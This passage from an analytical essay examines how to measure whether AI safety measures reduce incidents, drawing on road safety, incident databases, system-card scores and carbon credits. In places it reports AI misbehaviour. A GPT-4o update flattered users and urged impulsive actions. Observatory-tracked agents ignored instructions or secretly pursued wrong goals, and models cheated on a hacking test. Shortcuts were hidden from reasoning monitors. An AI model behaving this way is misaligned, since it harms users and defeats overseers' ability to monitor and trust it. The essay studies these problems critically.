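| 50 with few crashes | 180 | 219 | +22% | −9% |
| 100 with few crashes | 355 | 459 | +29% | −5% |

The true effect is zero in every row. In a simple comparison, an imaginary treatment at the 50 worst sites would appear to prevent 30% of crashes. The last column corrects for this, and its remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance.

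The correction is the empirical Bayes method, which the engineer Ezra Hauer helped to develop for road safety. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, explain that it removes the bias and also makes estimates more precise when a site has only two or three years of data. It uses the same blend as an insurer's credibility weighting:

**expected crashes = (Z × observed before + (1 − Z) × predicted before) × (predicted after ÷ predicted before)**

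To make the predictions, analysts model how crashes depend on traffic and road layout at similar untreated sites, and recalibrate the model each year for changes in weather, drivers and crash reporting. They blend the model's prediction with the treated site's own record, then multiply by the predicted change between the two periods.

MoDOT's *Data-Driven Safety Training*, from Missouri's transport department, applies the blend to 2.18 miles of highway. The prediction from national data is 9.83 crashes in three years, which the department scales down to 7.27 to fit Missouri. The road had 9 crashes. The blended estimate, which gives the road's own record a weight of about 0.31, is 7.81. If the department then improved the road and it had 7 crashes in the next three years, with no other changes, the simple reduction would be 22% (from 9) and the corrected one 10% (from 7.81).

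The correction has often made a large difference to evaluations. *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic* summarises Elvik's analysis of 36 before-and-after studies. Studies that controlled for nothing found reductions of 50% to 90%, while those that controlled for trends, regression to the mean and the movement of crashes to nearby roads found no statistically significant reduction. For British speed cameras, TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* reports that the correction cut the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions from 50% to 20%, although the sites were few and may not be representative.

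Some safety measures still look effective after correcting for trends and regression to the mean. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) estimates that mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York reduced casualties by 36% after these corrections.

AI companies can create the same bias without looking at incident records. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs any prompt. A company runs 10,000 risky prompts, 1,000 of them fail, and the company keeps those 1,000 as a test set of hard cases. If it runs the unchanged model on this test set, only about 100 prompts fail. The failure rate on these prompts has fallen from 100% to 10%, an apparent reduction of 90%. But about 900 of the 9,000 prompts that passed the first time would fail if the company ran them again.

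Real failures are less random than this. If 600 of the 1,000 failed prompts fail every time and the other 400 fail 5% of the time, the unchanged model fails 620 on the second run, an apparent reduction of 38%. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of running language models with fewer of their components active, reran one set of tests on an unchanged model with the prompts in a different order. The reported percentages imply that 47 of 472 attacks succeeded the first time and 49 the second, with 3 of the original 47 now failing. A test set made of those 47 attacks would have shown a 6% improvement even though the model had not changed. The bias could be larger for chatbots whose replies vary more from run to run.

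To correct for this, the company should run the old model again on the chosen test set, preferably several times, and use that result as the baseline. In the example with purely random failures, the old and new models would then both fail 10% of the prompts. The same check matters for OpenAI's self-harm tests, discussed earlier, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled poorly.

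### Published tests of safeguards

One relevant randomised trial took place on a social network rather than in an AI product. Twitter ran it for six weeks with Matthew Katsaros, a part-time adviser to the company. Some users who were about to post an offensive reply saw a prompt asking them to reconsider, while a randomly chosen control group saw no prompt.

People cancelled 9% of the prompted replies and revised 22%, and 37% of those revisions were less offensive. So about 17% of prompts were followed by an improvement. But the prompted users posted only 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but part of the gap probably comes from people who would have calmed down without a prompt. The 6% is the better estimate of the effect because it comes from a comparison with users who got no prompts. Twitter's follow-up analysis of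 over 200,000 prompts, reported by Social Media Today, found that people who saw a prompt were also less likely to write offensive replies later.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a trial of a safeguard on an AI product. The field experiment involved nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. After the chatbots were taken away, students who had used the plain one did 17% worse than those who never had AI, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study. The safeguards in the hint-giving version largely removed this loss. The experiment measured a real effect on people, although incident trackers don't usually count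 lower grades.

Most tests of chatbot safety have not measured harm. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that uses a second AI model to flag problems such as flattery, overconfidence and made-up facts. In a two-week field study of 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they became more aware of AI risks, but this did not necessarily change their behavior.

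*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) simulated conversations up to the chatbot's first concerning reply, then continued each one twice, once with the reply unchanged and once with a safer version. This comparison is impossible with real people. The safer version made the chatbot's next reply significantly less concerning. This is strong evidence about how one reply affects the next, but the study can't measure harm to users because its users were simulated.

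The standard safeguard for users at risk of suicide is to show them a crisis line number. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports little evidence that this works. It found only one study of uptake, in which about a third of users said they would call, but nobody checked whether they did.

Other research in mental health doesn't fill this gap. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports an exploratory randomised trial at the app company Woebot Health, but the trial tested a generative AI app as a whole rather than one safeguard. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) is an implementation study of how to bring in clinicians when a chatbot user may be suicidal. Such a study can show that the system is workable, but not how users would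 have fared without it.

None of these studies measures whether a safeguard reduces AI incidents in ordinary use, and there seems to be no published trial that does. Companies have the scale to run one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates that help ChatGPT notice risk building up over time, and refers to hundreds of millions of interactions. Delaying the updates even briefly for some randomly chosen users would have created a large comparison group.

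### Urgent fixes and withheld safeguards

People who run AI products argue that urgent fixes can't wait for a trial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Leaving half of all users with the faulty version for a month to measure the damage would have been indefensible.

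But a company can often learn from comparisons it is already making. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the release, OpenAI had run A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Favourable user ratings in those tests helped persuade it to launch. OpenAI had a comparison group but gave too much weight to whether people liked the replies. If it had also compared how often each version encouraged risky decisions, it might have caught the problem without delaying the release.

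Staged releases also create comparison groups. Engineers commonly release software to a small share of users first in case it breaks, so some users already get each new safeguard later than others. Randomizing the order in which users get it and recording which version each user had each day would add little or no delay. Gradually withdrawing a faulty update creates comparison groups too, because some users lose the update before others.

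The ethical objection to withholding a safeguard is strongest when we have good reason to think it works and the harm is grave. The objection is weaker when nobody knows how much the safeguard helps, as with a crisis-line message. A company can also compare two versions of a safeguard so that every user gets one, but this shows only which version is better.

A company can estimate the harm from a short delay. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and a fix would cut harmful replies from 10 to 6 per million. If a random half of users wait one day for the fix, the company can expect 50 harmful replies among them and 30 among the rest. If the fix did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. After two days the totals would be 100 and 60, and the probability would be about 0.2%, which meets the 0.5% threshold that the guidelines for AI trials set for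 new causal claims. But over those two days, the delay would expose users to 40 harmful replies that the fix would have prevented. That may be acceptable if the replies give bad advice about a cold, but probably not if they encourage users to attempt suicide.

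## Whether reports follow harm or follow attention

Every comparison so far depends on counting incidents, and almost every count misses some. A trend can still be accurate if the share of incidents reported stays the same. Checking whether that share has changed requires a second record of the same harm that doesn't depend on public attention. California has such a record for driverless cars.

### News reports and California's crash records

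California requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news stories. The database held 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. In the months both sources cover, it recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month.

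The two series barely move together, with a correlation of 0.12. News-based records are late by an average of 170 days, but shifting one series by up to six months raises the correlation only to 0.20, which is not statistically significant.

The paper also sorts each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on how high the count is and whether it is rising. It does this separately for each source, then measures how well the phases agree using Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

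**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Someone with only the news database could have inferred almost nothing about the phase in the official records.

The method makes the database look slightly worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months analysed (the stated dates span only 74), so the paper put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". Companies reported collisions throughout, so the official records were never in that phase and those 46 months could not match. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 months would have given a kappa of only about 0.4. The phases matched in 13 of those 39 months, or 33%, which is still weak agreement given that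 chance would produce roughly 21%.

The two sources also cover different events. Companies have to report minor collisions that newspapers wouldn't cover, and the news series appears to include supervised Teslas and some cars outside California. A news database could include every serious crash and still not match the company reports. The comparison is good evidence that news counts can't stand in for the number of collisions, but it provides little evidence about how well they track deaths and serious injuries.

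*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes having experts read the incidents as well as count them. It identifies three turning points in the news records: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a Cruise incident in June 2022 that marked its rollout in California, and the October 2023 crash that took Cruise off the road. The conference abstract concludes that the paper's framework should structure expert judgment, not replace it.

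This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers did the expert reading themselves, after analysing the official records. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that risk depends mostly on miles driven. That assumption rules out a rise in harm per mile, which is the change an incident rate is supposed to detect. They acknowledge that the reading found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

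### Media attention

Press interest is the most obvious reason for the reporting share to change. Journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly, so they may stop covering a harm once it becomes common.

A database can also generate some of the attention that leads to new reports. In early 2026, an AI Incident Database blog post described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Coverage like this can prompt victims to come forward and reporters to look for similar cases, which adds to the next count.

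Analysts can try to adjust incident counts for public attention. For deepfakes, the public health paper measures attention by Google searches for the word "deepfake" and removes the part of the incident count that searches predict. But people also search for deepfakes because deepfakes are hurting more people, so the adjustment can remove a real increase in harm.

The Loss of Control Observatory collects evidence that users themselves post on the social network X, so it doesn't rely on journalists. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how it searches for posts that mention AI, contain words suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discards most of these posts. A stronger one scores the rest from 0 to 9 on the evidence that an AI system secretly pursued the wrong goal or did something related, such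 as ignoring instructions. After merging duplicates, the researchers count posts that score at least 5 as incidents, including some that involved no harm.

This process reduced 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the growth in incidents with the growth in related posts:

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
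|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |
| Posts flagged as possible cases | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |

Accounting for how much people talk about misbehaving AI improves on a raw count of incidents. If only the amount of talk had increased, one would expect the 65 incidents to grow 1.7-fold, to about 111, but the Observatory found 319. Mistakes by the scoring model don't easily explain the gap, because a constant error rate would have produced only 1.7 times as many mistakes.

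But the comparison can't show whether people became more or less likely to post convincing evidence when they saw an agent misbehave. It also doesn't measure use, and several popular agents came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the rise could reflect more use, different reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave. The count is also sensitive to the cut-off, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A slightly stricter scoring model could remove most of them, so the Observatory would need to rescore old posts whenever it changed models.

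OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes July's near-doubling to more than 300 incidents as a record surge, but the Observatory had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If its method stayed the same, July was closer to a return to the late-winter level than to a new high. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, the monthly average was almost 230, so June was unusually quiet at roughly 160, and much of the near-doubling comes from using it as the baseline.

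### Investment in detection

A company that searches harder for misbehaviour by its models finds more of it. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Parekh writes that such episodes had been one-off stories a few months earlier. Suppose a company's models misbehave 10,000 times a quarter, and it finds 10 cases in one quarter and 5,000 in the next because it has started to search its logs. Its count rises 500-fold although the models' behaviour has not changed.

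Searching late can also raise the counts for earlier months. If the company goes through its July logs in September and finds 50 more cases, the July total compiled in August will have been 50 too low.

A similar problem arises in software security. Epoch AI (2026) examines a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws in July 2026 and judges that some of the increase almost certainly came from flaws becoming easier to find. It counts only flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, which excludes many poor submissions but can't correct for improvements in those organisations' own tools. Users may have become safer as the count rose, because a company can fix a flaw only after somebody finds it.

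Incidents can also become harder to see. Some of the Observatory's cases rest mainly on a model's written reasoning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Suppose one model takes 100 forbidden shortcuts, 80 of which appear in its written reasoning, and its successor takes 120, of which 30 appear. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would count over 60% fewer shortcuts, although the successor took 20% more.

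### Reasons to stay silent

Companies may keep quiet about harms they have found, since disclosure can bring lawsuits and bad press. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how much they disclose in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies registered with the commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings the companies involved made before and after each incident, then checked whether the filings mentioned the same type of risk.

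For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. This share depends partly on how finely one divides the types of risk, but 26% of incidents would still have no match even if a mention of any AI harm counted. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

That 2% is a share of 1,901 incidents that had already reached a public database, so it leaves out harms that nobody reported and is not a reporting rate for all AI harm. The filings exist to inform investors, not to log incidents, and a company may leave out an incident because it considers the cost too small to matter to investors. The study therefore can't show how much of the non-reporting is deliberate.

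Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of social harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings disclosed no matching risk before or after.

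If reporting varies this much, a change in the mix of harms can move the total in the wrong direction. Here is an invented company that reports 60% of its system failures and 5% of its social harms:

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Social harms | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| All harms | 200 | 250 | +25% |
| Recorded incidents | 65 | 40 | −38% |

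The company's overall reporting share fell from 32.5% to 16% in year two because the harm it caused shifted towards the type it rarely reports. It was no more secretive about either type than in year one.

Users also leave some incidents unreported. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that confidentiality rules may stop professional developers from posting transcripts, and that less technical users may not recognise misbehaviour. If agents spread from enthusiasts to ordinary offices, the Observatory could record a smaller share of incidents even as more people witness them.

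### Comparing two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents two lists have both missed:

**estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both**

Suppose journalists list 70 incidents and a consumer hotline also lists 70, with 27 on both. Together, the lists contain 113 different incidents. The hotline recorded 27 of the journalists' 70, or 39%. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, its own 70 are 39% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 70 × 70 ÷ 27, or about 181 incidents, of which 68 are on neither list.

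This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Attention usually makes that assumption false. Suppose there were really 300 incidents: 100 conspicuous ones, of which each list includes half, and 200 obscure ones, of which each list includes a tenth. Each list would then have 50 conspicuous incidents and 20 obscure ones. They would share 25 of the first kind and 2 of the second, which matches the lists above. The method would estimate 181 incidents instead of 300.

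Estimating each kind separately fixes this. It gives 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100 conspicuous incidents and 20 × 20 ÷ 2 = 200 obscure ones. But the second estimate is based on only two matches, and with one match it would have been 400.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, the obvious pair of lists for AI, both draw heavily on the news, so they will tend to include the same conspicuous events and the estimated total will probably be too low. The Observatory is more independent, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of its incidents in the AI Incident Database. However, many of the others may be absent because they don't meet the database's definition, and counting those as missed would make the estimate too high. An analyst would first have to limit both lists to events that qualify for both, such as agents deleting a customer's data.

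### Bounds on unreported cases

Without a suitable second list, an analyst can still calculate which changes in harm are consistent with the records. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, point to two statistical methods that researchers could apply to incident databases. Manski's bounds give the range of answers compatible with the data under weak assumptions. Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden bias would have to be to overturn a result.

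Suppose recorded incidents fall from 120 to 90 while use stays the same, an apparent reduction of 25%. If the share of incidents reported could be anywhere from 20% to 40% in each year, there were 300 to 600 real incidents in the first year and 225 to 450 in the second. Harm may have fallen by as much as 62.5% or risen by as much as 50%, so the records don't show whether it fell or rose.

A stronger assumption gives a more useful answer. If the reporting share rose or fell by no more than a fifth between the two years, harm fell by between 6% and 38%. A drop of a quarter in the reporting share, for example from 40% to 30%, would explain the entire result, and readers can judge whether a drop that large is plausible. The 6% to 38% range holds only if the true shares lie within the assumed limits, so those limits need evidence, such as an audit of past cases.

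### Correcting for late reports

The insurers' correction for late claims, dividing the reports so far by the share that has usually arrived by that stage, also works for incidents. An invented database at the end of June might look like this:

| Month of incident | Reports so far | Usual share reported by this stage | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| May | 35 | 70% | 50 |
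| June | 20 | 40% | 50 |

The raw figures show incidents falling by more than half in two months, but the corrected ones show no change. The latest months of an uncorrected database will tend to show this kind of false improvement.

The correction assumes that reports arrive as quickly as they used to. If publicity meant that half of June's reports had already come in, the right estimate for June would be 40, and the correction would hide a real fall of 20%. The AI Incident Database has two delays, one between the event and the first news story and another between the story and the database entry. Atherton (2025) notes that some entries added from August to October 2025 concerned events that had surfaced late or that editors processed well after the first reports. When editors clear a backlog, the second delay changes even if journalists report as quickly as before.

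Reporting delays also differ by type of harm. The public health paper gives a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicles but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot, but the gap is large enough to suggest that each type of harm needs its own correction. Correcting for delay also can't account for incidents that are never reported.

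### Planting test incidents

A company can estimate its detection rate by planting incidents and counting how many its reviewers find. Suppose it adds 200 simulated harmful conversations to its logs without telling the reviewers, and they flag 50 of them. The estimated detection rate is 25%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the reviewers also confirm 400 real incidents that year, the estimated total number of real incidents is 400 ÷ 0.25 = 1,600.

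The next year, with better tools, they find 100 of 200 planted conversations and 600 real incidents. The estimated total is 600 ÷ 0.5 = 1,200. Without the planted conversations, nobody could have known that estimated harm fell by 25% while the company's count rose by 50%.

Planting fake incidents to measure a company's detection rate works only if the fakes are as hard to find as real incidents. A company that plants crude examples will overestimate its detection rate and underestimate the harm it misses. It can reduce this error by copying real incidents that came to light outside its own detection process, such as through a user's complaint, and by keeping reviewers from learning to recognise the fakes. The test also doesn't measure how many detected incidents are published. If a company detects 50% of incidents and publishes 10% of those, the public sees 5%.

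Researchers can use official records to measure what share of incidents reaches a public database. If a researcher took 500 collisions from California's records and found 30 of them in the AI Incident Database, the reporting share for those collisions would be 6%. Repeating this for each year and each level of severity would show whether the share had changed and whether serious crashes are more likely to reach the database than minor ones.

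## How a baseline can be set so that it will be beaten

A company could find and publish every incident and still report a reduction that never happened, because it usually also chooses the baseline. Suppose an AI service has 100 incidents per million uses in a typical year, and its safety never changes. It can still appear to improve in at least five ways.

| What the company does | Baseline | Current figure | Apparent reduction |
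|---|---|---|---|
| Compares itself with an unusually bad year or a weak earlier model | 140 | 100 | 29% |
| Forecasts a 50% rise that would not have happened | 150 | 100 | 33% |
| Stops counting a fifth of incidents, for example by calling them user errors | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Retests only the 100 prompts that failed last time, half of which fail again | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Lets safety slip while it measures the baseline | 200 | 100 | 50% |

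These errors can combine. A baseline of 140 from a bad year and a narrowed count of 80 give a reduction of 43%.

Only the last method usually requires bad faith, and even that can happen by accident if a filter breaks while the baseline is being measured. Companies tend to add safeguards after a bad year, so comparisons with that year are subject to the regression to the mean discussed earlier. Engineers build tests from past failures because those are the problems they want to fix. Forecasters extend the most recent trend.

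Definitions can also narrow without any intent to mislead, because people check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868 between two models. OpenAI concluded that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, and published the score with a note. But suppose a grader marks 10 of 100 replies as failures, 4 of them wrongly, and misses 4 real failures. A company that rechecks only the marked failures will correct the count to 6, an apparent reduction of 40%, although the true number is still 10.

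### Three measurements of one ChatGPT update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, it announced that responses falling short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65% to 80%. The announcement includes three measurements for each of three topics, and the measurements differ widely.

| Topic | Real traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with the August GPT-5 |
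|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | −65% | −39% | −89% (compliance rose from 27% to 92%) |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% | −61% (from 77% to 91%) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About −80% | −42% | −94% (from 50% to 97%) |

The last column gives the fall in the share of responses that fail. For psychosis and mania, that share fell from 73% to 8%.

The *real traffic* figures are the closest to a change in an incident rate. OpenAI looks for relevant conversations in ordinary ChatGPT use and estimates how often the replies fall short of its written guidelines. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.03%. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

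A change in the detector could therefore look like a change in the model. Suppose the detector flags 500 real cases and 500 false alarms, and the model answers 50 of the real cases badly, for a failure rate of 5%. If a looser detector adds another 500 false alarms, the rate drops to 3.3% although the model has not changed. The self-harm figure is even harder to interpret because OpenAI attributes it to additional safeguards as well as the improved model.

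For the *clinicians' ratings*, psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August GPT-5. The smaller reductions they found may partly reflect disagreement among the raters, who reached the same verdict in only 71% to 77% of cases. Random rating errors make two models look more alike than they are. If the true failure rates were 30% and 6%, an 80% reduction, and each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, the clinicians would agree about 75% of the time and the measured rates would be about 36% and 19%, a reduction of only 47%.

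The automated tests use an AI grader and more than 1,000 conversations per topic. OpenAI built them around its models' past failures, then ran the August model on them rather than assuming that every past failure would happen again. But tests built this way leave out most of the conversations that the old model handled well, where a new model could do worse but not better.

Suppose an old model fails 100 of 1,000 conversations. Its successor fixes 80 of those failures but fails 30 of the other 900. On a test made of the 100 old failures, the reduction is 80%. Across all 1,000 conversations, failures drop from 100 to 50, so the true reduction is 50%.

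The three figures can't all measure the same change. If the new model fails 8% of the time on psychosis and mania, and that is 39% less than GPT-4o, then GPT-4o failed about 13% of the time and the August GPT-5 failed 73%. It would be surprising if the successor to GPT-4o had failed more than five times as often, so most of this gap probably comes from the choice of test conversations and graders.

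Some of it may be real, however. Combining the clinicians' figure with the one from real traffic would imply that the August model failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o. In that case, part of the 65% reduction only reversed a decline that came with the August model. Clinicians' ratings of that model would have helped to settle this, but OpenAI published none.

OpenAI took its headline range from real traffic rather than from its automated tests, which gave more flattering results. That was a reasonable way to describe the change since August. The range of 39% to 52% is more relevant to whether ChatGPT had become safer than it was when GPT-4o was the default, though it applies only to difficult conversations.

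### What happened to the scores later

OpenAI cautioned that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with those it reported in October, and it published the next set within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains new scores for the August and October models. The August model's failure rate on emotional reliance dropped from 49% to 31%, although the model had not changed. On one self-harm test, OpenAI had reported in October that the failure rate fell from 12.6% for the August model to 6.7% for the October model, a reduction of 47%. In November, both models failed 10.7% of the time. On another self-harm test, the reduction grew from 44% to 60%.

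The mental health result was more consistent, with a reduction of about 90% in both sets of scores. The October update probably made a large difference on those test conversations. The self-harm results vary too much to support a precise figure.

The November addendum also shows how much a reported improvement depends on which earlier model a company uses as the baseline. GPT-5.1 Instant, the new default model, failed 11.7% of the mental health tests. That was 84% lower than the August model's failure rate, but more than double the 5.6% rate of the October model it was replacing. OpenAI reported both comparisons and called the second a slight regression. Early results from A/B tests on real users suggested a slight improvement instead, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in them because the tests were small and bad responses are rare.

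The pattern recurs in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which uses newer tests where a simulated user responds to the model. In the self-harm test, 8.7% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages broke OpenAI's policies.

| Earlier model | Its failure rate | Change with GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 15.8% | −45% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4% | +263% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 7.6% | +14% |

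OpenAI uses GPT-5.3 Instant as the main comparison and judges the new model largely comparable to it. Always comparing against the immediate predecessor is a good rule because it stops a company from choosing a weak baseline. But several small declines in a row can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. Publishing older models' scores alongside, as OpenAI does here, largely solves this problem.

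These results can't be combined into one long-term trend. The older tests cover only the final reply in a conversation, while the newer ones cover every reply. OpenAI introduced the newer tests partly because models had come close to perfect scores on some of the old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, since policies, graders and test data all change. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and reports further improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

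Other laboratories' figures depend just as much on the choice of baseline. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1, which is a 68% reduction in the failure rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78%, so measured against that model the reduction is only 36%. Neither reduction is comparable with OpenAI's, because the companies use different conversations and standards.

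### How far tests built on failures exaggerate

One of OpenAI's tests reuses conversations in which people had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the new model made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on these conversations, but was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. Counting only repeats of known errors would have made the improvement look larger than it was.

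The GPT-6 Astra card contains a starker contrast between two tests. For the first, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did, a reduction of 100%. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on ordinary internal coding tasks, it found 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than with Sol. The two tests measure different behaviour, so selection does not explain the whole gap. Still, 53% is the better guide to everyday use, and OpenAI cautions that Astra's score of zero on the first test does not show that it would respect every limit elsewhere.

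OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method behind the 53% figure, is a promising alternative to tests built on failures. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how many replacements break OpenAI's rules. Most of the conversations are ordinary, so the test doesn't concentrate on the old model's weaknesses.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, compares predictions from simulated deployment with predictions from a baseline of challenging prompts. Among types of bad behaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The baseline was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A better score on hard cases is therefore weak evidence that incidents will fall. Hard cases are still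 useful for finding out what a model does in situations too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary traffic.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by running both on the same past conversations. With the new model, disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies, while disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. Only these two changes were statistically significant by OpenAI's test. The test used a lenient threshold of 10% and did not correct for checking many categories at once, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance.

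Outsiders can check very little of this. Willison complains that the November addendum gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain. Stamatis and Hull (2026) note that most published tests of mental health safety use small sets of simulated conversations whose relationship to real use is unknown. They instead audited more than 20,000 real conversations, but these were with a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where Stamatis works.

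### Forest carbon credits

The best-documented case of baselines set too high comes from forest conservation. To offset their emissions, some companies buy credits from REDD+ projects, which protect tropical forests. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that the project kept out of the atmosphere. A developer calculates the number of credits by forecasting how much forest would disappear without the project (the crediting baseline) and subtracting the amount that actually disappears.

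Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares without a protection project, and with the project it loses 200. The project earns credits for saving 800. If similar unprotected forests lost the equivalent of 280 hectares, the project saved only 80. The baseline was about 3.6 times the correct figure, but the claimed saving was ten times the correct figure, because the same 720-hectare error was added to a smaller number. An AI company that announces how many incidents its safeguard prevented faces the same problem.

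Early projects chose a "reference area" exposed to similar threats, measured its past deforestation, and used a model to project future losses. Some used averages from years that turned out to have unusually high deforestation. In a 2020 study of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon, West and colleagues pointed out that developers had based their forecasts on high deforestation before 2004. Brazil then tightened its controls, and deforestation fell sharply across the region until 2012, so projects could claim credit for a decline that government policy had caused. Only one of the 12 baselines showed a trend consistent with deforestation in synthetic controls, the weighted combinations of unprotected areas described earlier.

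In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. These countries had not had a comparable national fall in deforestation, so that could not explain the results. In the preprint, only 6 of the 26 sites they could analyse showed evidence of less deforestation than their synthetic controls. In the published version, the number was 8.

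Eighteen of the projects had published enough detail to check their credits. Under their own baselines, these projects could have generated up to 89 million credits by 2020. After replacing those baselines with the deforestation seen in the synthetic controls, West and colleagues estimated that only 5.5 million of the credits, or 6%, would represent real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

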